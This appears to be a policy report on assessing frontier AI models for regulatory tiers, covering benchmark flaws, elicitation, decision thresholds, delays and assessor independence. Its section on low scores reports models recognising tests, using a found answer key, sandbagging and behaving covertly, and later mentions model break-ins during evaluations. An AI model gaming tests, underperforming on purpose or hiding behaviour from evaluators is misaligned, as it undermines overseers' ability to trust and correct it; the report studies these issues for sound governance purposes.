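ARC Prize treats both scores as valid answers to different questions. The Standard harness compares models from different companies under equal conditions, while the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. For a hazard assessment the higher score is usually more relevant, since a criminal would use those features too. But officials who want to know how much a new model has improved need scores from the same harness. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score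 came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a very large gain.

### Faulty test questions

Capability tests sometimes contain flawed questions. The AI industry has widely used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects, to measure progress. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). At least six engineers reviewed each one, and they found that 59.4% of the 138 had serious flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve. One problem, for example, accepted a solution only if it used a particular function name that the instructions never mentioned. Because the audit covered only problems that o3 had failed to solve consistently, the rate for the whole set could be much lower.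 The roughly 82 flawed problems it found make up 16% of the 500.

Those flawed questions make models look less capable than they are, but OpenAI also found an error that makes them look more capable. Every leading model it checked could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions, which means that developers had trained the models on material from the test. A score on SWE-bench Verified could therefore include both errors, and nobody could tell from the score alone which was larger.

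OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, and then withdrew the recommendation later the same year. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the test's 731 tasks as suspicious. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of these broken, while panels of five engineers reviewing the same tasks judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the whole test was broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an informal audit that found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. The two estimates are compatible because OpenAI also counted tasks with checks so lenient that an incomplete answer could pass.

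Leading models' scores on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If the broken 30% of tasks had been impossible to pass, no model could have scored above 70%, so models must have passed some of them. A regulator who had set a threshold at 75% would have had no good way to tell what crossing it meant.

OpenAI deserves credit for publishing both audits, which cast doubt on scores it had reported. The audits also show how much work a trustworthy test requires. Three experts had reviewed each problem in SWE-bench Verified before its release in 2024, and many flaws still went unnoticed. An assessor whose test triggers legal duties would need to repeat such audits as models improve, because bad questions matter most when models have solved nearly all the good ones.

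### From test scores to real harm

Even a flawless test could mislead officials if success on it didn't carry over to the real world. In biology, the best evidence on this comes from a randomised trial of large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions at a laboratory in Massachusetts over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

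The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to have access to the internet and the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to have access to the internet alone. The models ran without the safety filters that might have blocked some answers. Each person worked alone on five tasks that together imitated producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The staff who judged the results did not know which group had produced each sample.

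The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). A difference of one person is too small to show that the models helped or hindered anyone. The group with AI models did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3%), but none of these differences was statistically significant in the full sample.

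The researchers then combined the results from all the tasks, in an analysis they had not planned before the trial, and estimated that access to AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). AI access could therefore lower the success rate by about a quarter or more than double it, though the analysis gave an 85.5% probability that the effect was positive. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people completed the step in the AI group than in the group without AI.

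The trial's finding of "no significant difference" is weak evidence that there was no difference, and it is better evidence against a huge effect than against a moderate one. Hong and colleagues planned the trial on the assumption that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish. So few people in either group did that, by their calculation, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing.

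Models that outperformed experts on written biology tests gave novices surprisingly little visible help. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts phrase the questions in written tests and can spot wrong answers, while a beginner may not know what to ask. Laboratory work also requires manual skill, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. The models frequently suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials. But some participants may not have made full use of the models, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for analysis.

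The result is hard to apply to a decision about a model in late 2026, because the participants used models from mid-2025 and OpenAI alone has since released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. The trial is relevant to OpenAI's High level in biology, which concerns help for novices, but not to its Critical level. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as an estimate of the worst case. A regulator could fairly conclude from the trial that a high score on a biology quiz doesn't prove that a model is dangerous when a novice uses it, but could not conclude that current models are safe.

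Tests can also understate harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes models that researchers adjusted to sound warm and empathetic. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, but scored about as well on standard benchmarks as more reliable models.

### Why a low score is weaker evidence than a high one

A model that writes a working exploit in a well-supervised test has shown that it can, but a failure may mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the testers used poor prompts, too few tools or too little time. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore describes the worst behaviour found in an assessment as only a lower bound on the harm a model could do. High scores can also mislead if answers leaked or the model cheated. Testers can often find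 those problems by reading through what the model did, but they have no comparable way to tell whether a model that failed would have succeeded with better prompts.

Drawing out a model's abilities is called elicitation, and doing it badly is called under-elicitation. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of how academic papers report AI capabilities, argues that a capability claim that omits the elicitation method is only a claim about one test set-up. It cites work by METR in which changing the elicitation made a much larger difference on certain tasks than changing the model version.

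*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a clear example that OpenAI found in July 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 13.3% on the public version of the puzzle games. The test software deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The software also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. OpenAI turned on two settings, one that kept the reasoning and one that summarised the record instead of cutting it. The score rose to 38.3%, not far below OpenAI's estimate of 48% for the average human tester.

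OpenAI looked for the problem because it wanted a higher score. If a high score had brought legal duties, OpenAI would have had good reason to accept the 13.3% score.

Low scores are also weaker evidence because models can often detect that they are being tested. Researchers call this *evaluation awareness*, a term that need not imply consciousness. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which Anthropic examined the internal activity of its models. Anthropic found signs that the model had detected a test in about 26% of SWE-bench Verified problems and 16% of an evaluation of destructive coding, but in fewer than 1% of real conversations. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports evaluation awareness in separate experiments on 37 openly available models.

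Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does, and there is some evidence that it can. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which models behaved covertly more often when researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about being in a test. The effect on scores can be positive or negative. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had recognised a web-research benchmark, found the answer key and used it, which would raise its score. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, experiments have also shown sandbagging, in which a model performs worse in a test than it could. This evidence is weaker than the findings on test recognition, and it doesn't show that any developer has released a hazardous model because the model hid an ability.

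Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that a test can still show that a model is capable of something even if the model recognised the test, but it may not show that the model stays below a limit. They imagine a model that schemes against its users in 5% of tests, where the limit is 10%. If recognising the tests reduces scheming by 20 percentage points, the real rate is 25%, and the model is over the limit despite passing. Running more of the same tests would make the 5% estimate more precise but no closer to 25%.

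METR found Sol's open misbehaviour partly reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI could detect worse kinds. METR says it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. Testers would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to rule that out, and they don't normally get it before a release.

### How errors add up across many models

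Suppose a regulator tests 40 models, 4 of which exceed the hazard threshold. The test flags 80% of the models above the threshold (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 90% of those below it (its specificity). On average, the results would be as follows.

| | Above the threshold | Below the threshold | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 3.2 | 3.6 | 6.8 |
| Not flagged | 0.8 | 32.4 | 33.2 |
| Total | 4 | 36 | 40 |

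The test flags 6.8 models, and 3.6 of those flags are wrong. A flagged model therefore has only a 47% chance (3.2/6.8) of being above the threshold, even though the test sounds accurate. Harmless models outnumber hazardous ones by nine to one, so a small error rate among them produces many false alarms. A model the test clears still has a 2.4% chance (0.8/33.2) of being hazardous.

Under-elicitation would lower the test's sensitivity. If it fell to 50%, the test would miss two of the four hazardous models, and the chance that a cleared model was hazardous would rise from 2.4% to 5.8%. These error rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for current AI tests. To calculate them, researchers would need a set of models whose true hazard they had established another way, and no such set exists.

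### A rule for choosing the tier

Officials have to put each model in a tier, and the tier they choose can be too high or too low. Let C<sub>over</sub> be the loss from placing a harmless model in the upper tier, and C<sub>under</sub> the loss from leaving a hazardous model in the lower tier. Let *p* be the probability that the model belongs in the upper tier.

If officials choose the upper tier, they are wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost of error is (1 − *p*) × C<sub>over</sub>. If they choose the lower tier, it is *p* × C<sub>under</sub>. The upper tier is the better choice when

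*p* × C<sub>under</sub> > (1 − *p*) × C<sub>over</sub>,

which rearranges to

*p* > C<sub>over</sub> / (C<sub>over</sub> + C<sub>under</sub>).

If missing a hazardous model is nine times as bad as burdening a harmless one, the cut-off is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. Officials should then place a model in the upper tier if the chance that it is hazardous exceeds 10%, even if it is probably harmless. The table applies the rule to the 40 models, with three different values in place of nine.

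| Cost of missing a hazard, compared with a needless burden | Cut-off | Flagged model (*p* = 47%) | Cleared model (*p* = 2.4%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 50% | Lower tier | Lower tier |
| 9 times as high | 10% | Upper tier | Lower tier |
| 50 times as high | 2% | Upper tier | Upper tier |

The test affects the decision only in the middle row. If the two errors are equally harmful, a flag from this test is too weak to justify the upper tier, and if a miss is 50 times as harmful as a false alarm, a clean result is too weak to justify the lower tier. In both cases, testing would be worth the money only if the regulator had a better test.

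In the middle case, even this mediocre test is very useful. Count each needless burden as one unit and each missed hazard as nine. Without a test, the errors would total 36 units whether all 40 models were put in the upper tier or the lower one. With the test, the expected total is 3.6 + (0.8 × 9) = 10.8 units. Unreliability is therefore a poor reason to ignore assessments of AI, unless their errors are much worse than in this example.

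### Who should set the cost ratio?

The probability *p* is a scientific estimate, but the relative weight of the two errors is a political choice, like the level of acceptable risk. The errors harm different people. Needless duties burden the developer and the users who get a useful model later or in a weaker form. A missed hazard can harm, for example, patients in a hospital whose computers are shut down by criminals. No experiment can establish how many delayed medical discoveries are as bad as one death in an attack. Some governments may also want to treat an irreversible disaster as worse than many small accidents that together kill the same number of people.

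*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a similar division of work for certifying AI systems. A public authority would announce an acceptable failure rate, and testers would measure whether a system meets it. The paper compares the acceptable rate to a speed limit, which reflects how many accidents a society will tolerate for the sake of getting around. Its statistical method suits products such as automatic brakes, because it measures random faults rather than deliberate attacks. The method would not measure how hazardous a model is when a criminal uses it, but the argument for setting the standard publicly and in advance applies just as well to that hazard.

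The ratio also depends on what the upper tier requires. If it requires developers to run more tests and report the results, a miss might be 99 times as bad as a needless burden, which gives a cut-off of 1%. If it bans release, a miss might be only three times as bad, which gives a cut-off of 25%. The developer of a model with a 15% chance of being hazardous would then have to test and report, but could still release it. An expert body should therefore publish a probability, or at least a range, instead of a yes or no. If it announces only that a model is "not above the threshold", it has applied its own cut-off without telling the public what it is.

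Experts may not be good at estimating such probabilities, though. Before the biology trial, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Both predictions were far too high, and so was the predicted benefit from AI. An expert body should publish the reasons for its estimates and track how accurate they turn out to be, but it can't wait for perfect accuracy before making estimates.

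### Margins, repeat tests, provisional tiers and the burden of proof

The expected-cost rule shows how wide a *safety margin* should be. Suppose again that the upper tier starts at a score of 80. The test's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points, and assessors had no prior reason to expect one score more than another. If the two errors are equally bad, no margin is needed. With a cut-off of 10%, officials should place every model that scores above 73.6 in the upper tier, because a model with that score has a 10% chance of a true score above 80. With a cut-off of 1%, the threshold falls to 68.4.

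Margins are simple and predictable, and they work well when a result is far from the threshold. METR estimated that the time horizon of OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was between 75 and 350 minutes. Despite this wide range, METR could still call the model a low-risk improvement on its predecessors because even the top of the range was less than six hours. A margin is less useful against a mistake in the method. One wide enough to allow for the 37-point gap between Astra's two puzzle scores would catch many harmless models.

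Repeat testing can reduce that kind of error, but only if the second test differs from the first. Running METR's coding tasks on Sol again under the same scoring rules would not have resolved the disagreement about cheating. Assessors could instead change the harness, bring in a new team or watch people use the model, as Hong and colleagues did.

The effect of a second test also depends on which models take it. For the 40 models, assume again that a missed hazard costs nine times as much as a false alarm, and that the second test has the same error rates as the first but its errors are independent. A developer whose model had failed would naturally ask for a retest. If a clean second result were enough to escape the upper tier, false alarms would fall from 3.6 to about 0.4, but missed hazards would rise from 0.8 to 1.4, and the total cost would rise from 10.8 to 13.3 units. If the regulator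 instead retested the models that had passed, and moved up any that failed the second time, the cost would fall to 8.3 units, before counting the price of the tests. A model with one failure and one pass still has a 16% chance of being hazardous, which is high enough at this cost ratio to place it in the upper tier.

A *provisional tier* applies some or all of the upper tier's duties while assessors gather better evidence. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers voluntarily did something similar in 2025, strengthening their safeguards because they could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold. OpenAI did the same for Astra in August 2026. Canada takes the opposite approach with species, giving no legal protection to those with too little data. Because a provisional placement is temporary, a mistaken one does less harm, which justifies a lower cut-off.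 But the law must specify what happens if the evidence is still unclear when the provisional period ends. If the model then dropped to the lower tier automatically, its developer would have a strong incentive to wait. If it stayed in the upper tier indefinitely, the assessors would have little reason to hurry.

The *burden of proof* determines who loses when the evidence remains unclear. A developer gains from weak tests if doubt keeps its model in the lower tier, but from thorough tests if doubt puts it in the upper tier. The burden should therefore usually fall on the developer, at least once its model has crossed a compute threshold or failed an initial test. Levy and Perl also want developers to supply the evidence and to recertify a system after any significant update.

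A developer can't prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because someone might still find a prompt that elicits it. Even to show with 99% confidence that a model's safeguards fail on fewer than one harmful request in a thousand, a developer would need to test about 4,600 randomly chosen requests without a failure, and attackers don't choose their requests at random. If the law demanded proof of safety, every model in doubt would stay in the upper tier permanently, and developers would have no reason to test.

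A more realistic duty would be to show that the testing was at least as thorough as a capable attacker's efforts. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines a developer's promise to run deeper tests, using better prompts, extra training and software tools, whenever a first round "cannot rule out" a hazardous ability. It gives the promise only 50% because the developer had not shown that these methods would match what potential attackers might do. A law could require that evidence, such as the time, tools and money the testers used, and let officials apply the cut-off to whatever doubt remained. Thorough testing is expensive, so the duty suits a company that can afford a huge training run better than a university group with a small model. A public body might have to run the tests for the university group.

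## How much delay between assessment and legal effect is tolerable?

Thorough testing usually justifies a delay of a few weeks, and so does giving the developer a fair chance to answer the results. Several more months are hard to justify, because the length of task that the best AI models can complete has recently doubled about every four months. Lawmakers can make a slow procedure less dangerous by applying some duties immediately and settling the final tier later.

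### Where the time goes

Assessors need access to a model before they can test it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that, for an unreleased model, METR staff first set up access controls and deal with faults in an unfamiliar interface. The controls protect the developer's secrets, but the law could require developers to prepare them during the model's training. Waiting any longer for a developer to decide whether to cooperate only postpones the assessment.

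METR makes six attempts at each task, about 1,000 in all. These could in theory finish in a day, but an evaluation takes at least one to two weeks because the test software breaks, some tasks need repair and reviewers have to check for cheating. Skipping the checks for cheating would save little time and could ruin the result, as METR's widely varying estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol showed.

Deeper investigations take longer. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's progress, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It published its report a week later, after Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Redacting a report to protect trade secrets needn't delay a legal decision, since an assessor could send officials the full report before publishing an edited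 version.

A developer should also have a short period to reply, because its engineers may know that a test was set up wrongly. A reply can even save time by exposing the kind of unexplained assumption that undid the EU's classification of titanium dioxide. Once officials have the finding and the reply, they need some time to choose the right duties, but most further delay makes the outcome neither more accurate nor fairer. Canadian ministers, for example, held back assessments of marine fish for long periods, which did not improve the science.

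A grace period after designation is fair when a duty takes time to carry out. A company may need months to hire an auditor, but it can restrict access to a model within days. Giving both duties the same grace period delays the restriction needlessly.

Lawsuits can correct mistakes, but they are often the slowest step. In April 2023 the European Commission designated Zalando, an online fashion retailer, as a very large platform. Zalando sued, and the EU's General Court upheld the designation in September 2025, 28 months later, according to the Commission's *On the application of Article 33 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2025). A challenge in the EU courts doesn't normally suspend a decision, so the public can still be protected during a long case. In California, by contrast, a judge blocked the glyphosate warnings while the case continued.

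Extra testing can improve a finding without delaying every duty. Take again the regulator with 40 models, 4 of them hazardous, whose test flags on average 3.2 of the hazardous models and 3.6 of the harmless ones. Suppose each model stays in use for a year, and in that time a missed hazard does nine units of harm and a needless burden does one. The regulator can retest the models that passed and flag any that fail the second time.

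| What the regulator does | Cost if the retest takes one month | Cost if it takes two months |
|---|---|---|
| Designates the flagged models and never retests | 10.8 | 10.8 |
| Waits for the retest before designating any model | 10.6 | 12.9 |
| Designates the flagged models at once, then retests the others | 8.5 | 8.7 |

In this example, waiting one month for better evidence is barely worthwhile, and waiting two months is worse than having no second test. The regulator does best by acting on the first result and correcting it later.

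### How far models advance during a delay

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* estimates that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles roughly every four months. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, used METR's data to estimate a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024, or 4 months with Claude Mythos Preview included. Anthropic also cites METR's measurements, so the two estimates are probably not independent.

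If the time horizon doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 2<sup>*m*/4</sup> in *m* months. The table compares this with two other measures. The AI safety firm Lyptus Research found that the horizon for offensive hacking tasks had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a capabilities index, and the best score on it has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024.

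| Delay | Growth if the horizon doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 5.7 months | Rise in Epoch's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 1.1 times | 1 point |
| 4 months | 2 times | 1.6 times | 5 points |
| 9 months | 4.8 times | 3 times | 10.5 points |
| 14 months | 11 times | 5.5 times | 16 points |

Epoch's steady line is compatible with repeated doubling, though it looks less alarming. A horizon that doubles three times a year would also rise in a straight line on a scale that counted each doubling as one step. A nine-month rise on Epoch's index is about the difference between GPT-5, released in August 2025, and GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026.

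The four-month figure is least certain for the most capable models. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Its January test suite had 228 tasks, and only 31 took people eight hours or more (METR, 2026). AISI's cyber suite had six tasks that long, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still described these abilities as getting harder to measure.

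Equal multiples of the horizon may not represent equal progress either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Horizons also depend on the kind of work. METR (2026) describes follow-up research in which they were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen than for software tasks.

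The trend could overstate or understate progress in practice. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the horizon for real work inside OpenAI, at an 80% success rate, grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend predicts. By contrast, METR's investigation of Anthropic estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at nearly twice its earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Doubling every four months is a reasonable planning assumption for the next few months, but a poor basis for forecasting several years ahead.

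A horizon 4.8 times as long doesn't mean 4.8 times as much danger. The assessed model's own horizon doesn't normally grow at this rate, because most of the gain comes from newer models. A nine-month delay therefore risks designating a model after the developer has replaced it. A law could apply the designation to later versions until tests show that they belong in a lower tier.

A longer procedure also has to start earlier. Suppose lawmakers want duties in place by the time a developer's models reach a horizon of 40 hours. A four-month procedure would have to start when the models reach a horizon of 20 hours, a nine-month procedure at 8.4 hours, and a fourteen-month procedure at 3.5 hours. A slow procedure would therefore draw in more developers whose models are still far from the threshold, and some of those models might never reach it.

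### How long existing laws allow

The table applies the four-month doubling time to periods set by several laws and schemes. These periods cover different stages, so a short period doesn't mean the whole procedure is fast.

| Scheme | What the period covers | Length | Growth in AI time horizons |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developer's notice that its model meets the capability condition | Up to 2 weeks | 1.1 times |
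| Executive Order 14409 | Government access before release to trusted partners | Up to 30 days | 1.2 times |
| US temporary drug scheduling | Public notice before the order | At least 30 days | 1.2 times |
| EU Digital Services Act | Notice of designation to the start of extra duties | 4 months | 2 times |
| Canada's Species at Risk Act | Cabinet's decision after it receives an assessment | 9 months | 4.8 times |
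| International bank rules | BNP Paribas's move to a higher bucket until it needs more capital | About 13 months | 10 times |

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms and search engines, places its heaviest duties on services that the Commission designates as having at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. These duties include assessing and reducing risks to society and paying for an outside audit every year. They begin four months after the Commission notifies the company of the designation, under a rule reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*.

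The total delay can be longer than those four months, as it was for ChatGPT. OpenAI reported about 159.1 million average monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function for the six months to 31 March 2026, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*. The Commission designated it on 31 August, with duties to follow by January 2027 (European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). That deadline falls about nine months after the measurement period ended, even though the service had more than three times the required number of users. The Commission also had to decide whether a chatbot could legally be classified as a search engine.

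ChatGPT already had some duties before its designation. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that the Commission and OpenAI had treated it as subject to the general rules for search engines since 2024. Such basic duties make a late designation less harmful.

The Commission thinks the procedure is fast, and cites the shopping site Shein. Shein opened its marketplace to other sellers in the EU in June 2023, reported 108 million monthly users the following February, and was designated two months later. With the four-month grace period, the extra duties began about 14 months after the marketplace opened. That is quick for a law that applies only once a company has many users, but a hazardous AI model could do serious harm with very few.

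### Acting before the final decision

American drug law lets officials act before scientists finish a full evaluation. Under the U.S. Code, the Attorney General can temporarily place a substance in Schedule I to avoid an "imminent hazard to the public safety". The Attorney General must publish the reasons and notify the health department at least 30 days beforehand, and must consider the department's comments but doesn't need its usual evaluation. The order lasts two years, and the Attorney General can extend it by a year while proceedings for permanent control continue. The law doesn't allow judicial review of the order.

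The DEA (2017) used this power against chemical relatives of fentanyl, a very strong opioid. On 29 December 2017, it gave notice of an order that it could issue from 29 January 2018. The order covered a whole class of substances, so officials didn't need a new one for each variant. An AI designation could cover small changes to a model in the same way. But an emergency measure can outlast its original deadline. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Scheduling of Controlled Substances* explains that Congress later passed a law to continue the temporary control.

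For certain newly approved medicines, American law limits the delay between evaluation and legal effect. When the health department recommends placing such a drug in Schedules II to V, the Attorney General must issue an interim rule within 90 days of the recommendation or the drug's approval, whichever comes later. The rule takes effect immediately, and people can comment or request a hearing before it becomes final. This is a good model for AI when an independent assessor has already found a hazard, because the developer can contest the finding without postponing the duties.

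The United States also has an emergency procedure for wildlife. If a species faces a significant risk, the government can protect it as soon as it publishes a rule, according to the eCFR's *Emergency rules*. It must give detailed reasons and notify the states in which the species lives. The rule expires after 240 days unless officials complete the normal procedure. The government must withdraw the rule if it lacks substantial evidence, according to a statutory note reproduced by CustomsMobile.

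For AI, the wildlife rules are a better starting point than temporary drug scheduling. Their 240-day limit would allow time for an investigation as long as METR's at Anthropic, plus several months for a reply and a decision. The two years allowed for drugs could be longer than the model stays in use. An emergency order could also cost a developer far more than a mistaken wildlife listing usually costs a single landowner, so the developer should be able to ask a judge for a quick hearing while the order stays in force.

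Emergency powers are less necessary if duties don't have to wait for a designation. Under the EU's AI Act, crossing the compute threshold normally triggers the duties, and nothing in Article 52 suspends them while the Commission considers the developer's objections. The Digital Services Act, by contrast, imposes no extra duties until four months after the Commission's decision.

Standing duties to secure, monitor and test a model can begin even earlier, during training, because they depend on compute or spending rather than on an assessor's finding.

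Suspension, which the FRONTIER Act would allow in an emergency, is the fastest and most disruptive option. The export controls reportedly placed on two Anthropic models in June 2026 lasted only 18 days, but they show that a government can restrict models without a published expert finding. A suspension power should require evidence specific to the model, written reasons and a fixed end date. It should also let officials stop only the dangerous activity, such as a test connected to the internet, while repairs and safety research continue.

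### When the model is dangerous before release

A review timed to public release doesn't prevent harm during testing. The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, for example, all happened during evaluations. The 30-day access period in Executive Order 14409 wouldn't have prevented them, because it applies before a developer gives a model to trusted partners.

Developers also use models before the public can. In March 2026, a month before the limited release of Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked 130 research staff how much the model increased their output. The median answer was about fourfold, although Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat smaller. A model's research capabilities can therefore affect the next model before an assessor has seen the current one.

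Released models can also give officials an outdated picture of progress. Anthropic published an estimate that its progress had sped up by a factor of 1.7. METR's figure was 1.9, and Infobae reports that the difference came from including unreleased models. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the evidence suggested that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". No federal law would turn such a finding into a legal duty.

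It would be better to run the first hazard check before a model gets tools or network access that could let it affect outside systems, or before staff use it widely for AI research. The developer could run automated tests then and call in outside assessors if the results came near a threshold. The developer would also have to show that its containment worked, because a model whose hazard level is uncertain can do damage if the test environment is badly configured.

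One early assessment isn't enough to clear a final model, because models can improve substantially before they are finished. AISI found that a newer version of Mythos Preview could complete both of AISI's simulated attacks on company networks. It completed the second, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

A developer may train many versions of a model, and fully testing each one would take a week or more. Assessors could reserve full evaluations for large gains in capability or new kinds of access, and rely on standing security duties between evaluations. The law would need to apply those duties explicitly to development, because lawyers already dispute whether the EU's AI Act covers a model that escapes during a test.

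## Who should the assessors be, and what makes them independent?

A quick assessment is worth acting on only if the assessor can see the evidence and has no strong reason to prefer one answer. Evaluators who work inside a developer see the most evidence, but the developer chooses them and can remove evidence from their reports. Ministers have similar power over a government testing institute. While there are only about five leading developers, a public institute with a legal right to test models is probably the best body to make findings that trigger legal duties, if it has enough staff. Private verifiers could help it, but a verifier that a developer chooses and pays has too much to lose from an unwelcome finding.

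### Five kinds of assessor

| Assessor | Expertise | Access | Speed | Secrecy | Accountability | Main conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel, such as the EU's | Broad, but part-time | Through the AI Office | Slow if it needs documents | Moderate | Gives reasons for its alerts | Members' ties to industry |
| Government testing institute | Strong in testing | Voluntary, unless a law says otherwise | Weeks, if it has the staff | Good | To ministers and the legislature | Ministers who want AI investment |
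| Intelligence agency, such as the NSA | Strong in hacking, narrower elsewhere | Voluntary under Executive Order 14409 | Up to 30 days of access | Best | Mostly behind closed doors | Its own use of software flaws |
| Licensed private verifier | Varies by firm | By contract and licence | Fast, if verifiers are available | Varies by firm | To the licensing authority | The developer is its client |
| Evaluator embedded in a developer | Strong, but in small teams | Widest | Can start before release | Depends on the developer's controls | Mainly through its publications | It needs the developer's goodwill |

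The EU's panel can weigh evidence from many fields, but part-time experts who have to ask for documents can't run a testing programme. They are better suited to reviewing another body's findings. The NSA can compare a model's exploits with classified ones, but it has less expertise in pathogens. It also breaks into foreign computers, so it may want to keep secret a flaw that the public would want fixed.

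Protecting confidential information is a problem for small private bodies, because an evaluator with access to unreleased models is an attractive target. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents that it considered near-misses. In March, attackers stole a key to public models and used up a large amount of METR's credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information in either incident.

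### Independent of whom?

An assessor's independence from the developer depends mostly on money. Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays for the work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developer they assess. Accenture is probably too large to depend on Anthropic, but a damaging report could put their joint business at risk as well as the evaluation contract.

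An assessor that takes no money from developers may still depend on ministers. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is part of a government department. In February 2025, ministers changed its name from the AI Safety Institute and said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Ministers can therefore narrow the range of risks it tests for, although UK AISI argues that independent evaluators have no conflict of interest in choosing those risks. In the United States, President Trump dismissed the NSA's Director in April 2025. Both episodes show how much control politicians have over these bodies, although neither concerned a finding about an AI model.

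Independence from the wider AI industry is harder to define. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, now one of its embedded assessors, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined. Although the refusal is reassuring, the owners of an evaluator that AI companies might buy have a reason to stay on good terms with all of them. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues that evaluation, which was meant to reduce the danger from AI, ended up helping the companies that build it. Excluding everyone with industry experience would leave few people who could run the tests, so it is more realistic to require assessors to publish their interests and observe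 a waiting period between jobs.

The next table sets out the protections that each kind of assessor has now or would have under current proposals.

| Assessor | Appointment and tenure | Funding | Disclosure of interests | Right of access | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU scientific panel | The Commission appoints members for two years, renewable | The Commission pays for requested tasks | Public declarations | The AI Office can refuse a request | Rules provide for publishing its opinions |
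| UK AI Security Institute | Staff work for a government department | Government budget | Civil service rules | Agreements with developers | The government has the final say |
| NSA | The President can dismiss the Director | Congress | Internal rules | None if a developer declines | No duty to publish |
| Verifier under the FRONTIER Act | The developer chooses it from licensed bodies | The developer | Depends on the licensing rules | Operations and records | The government gets the result when the developer does |
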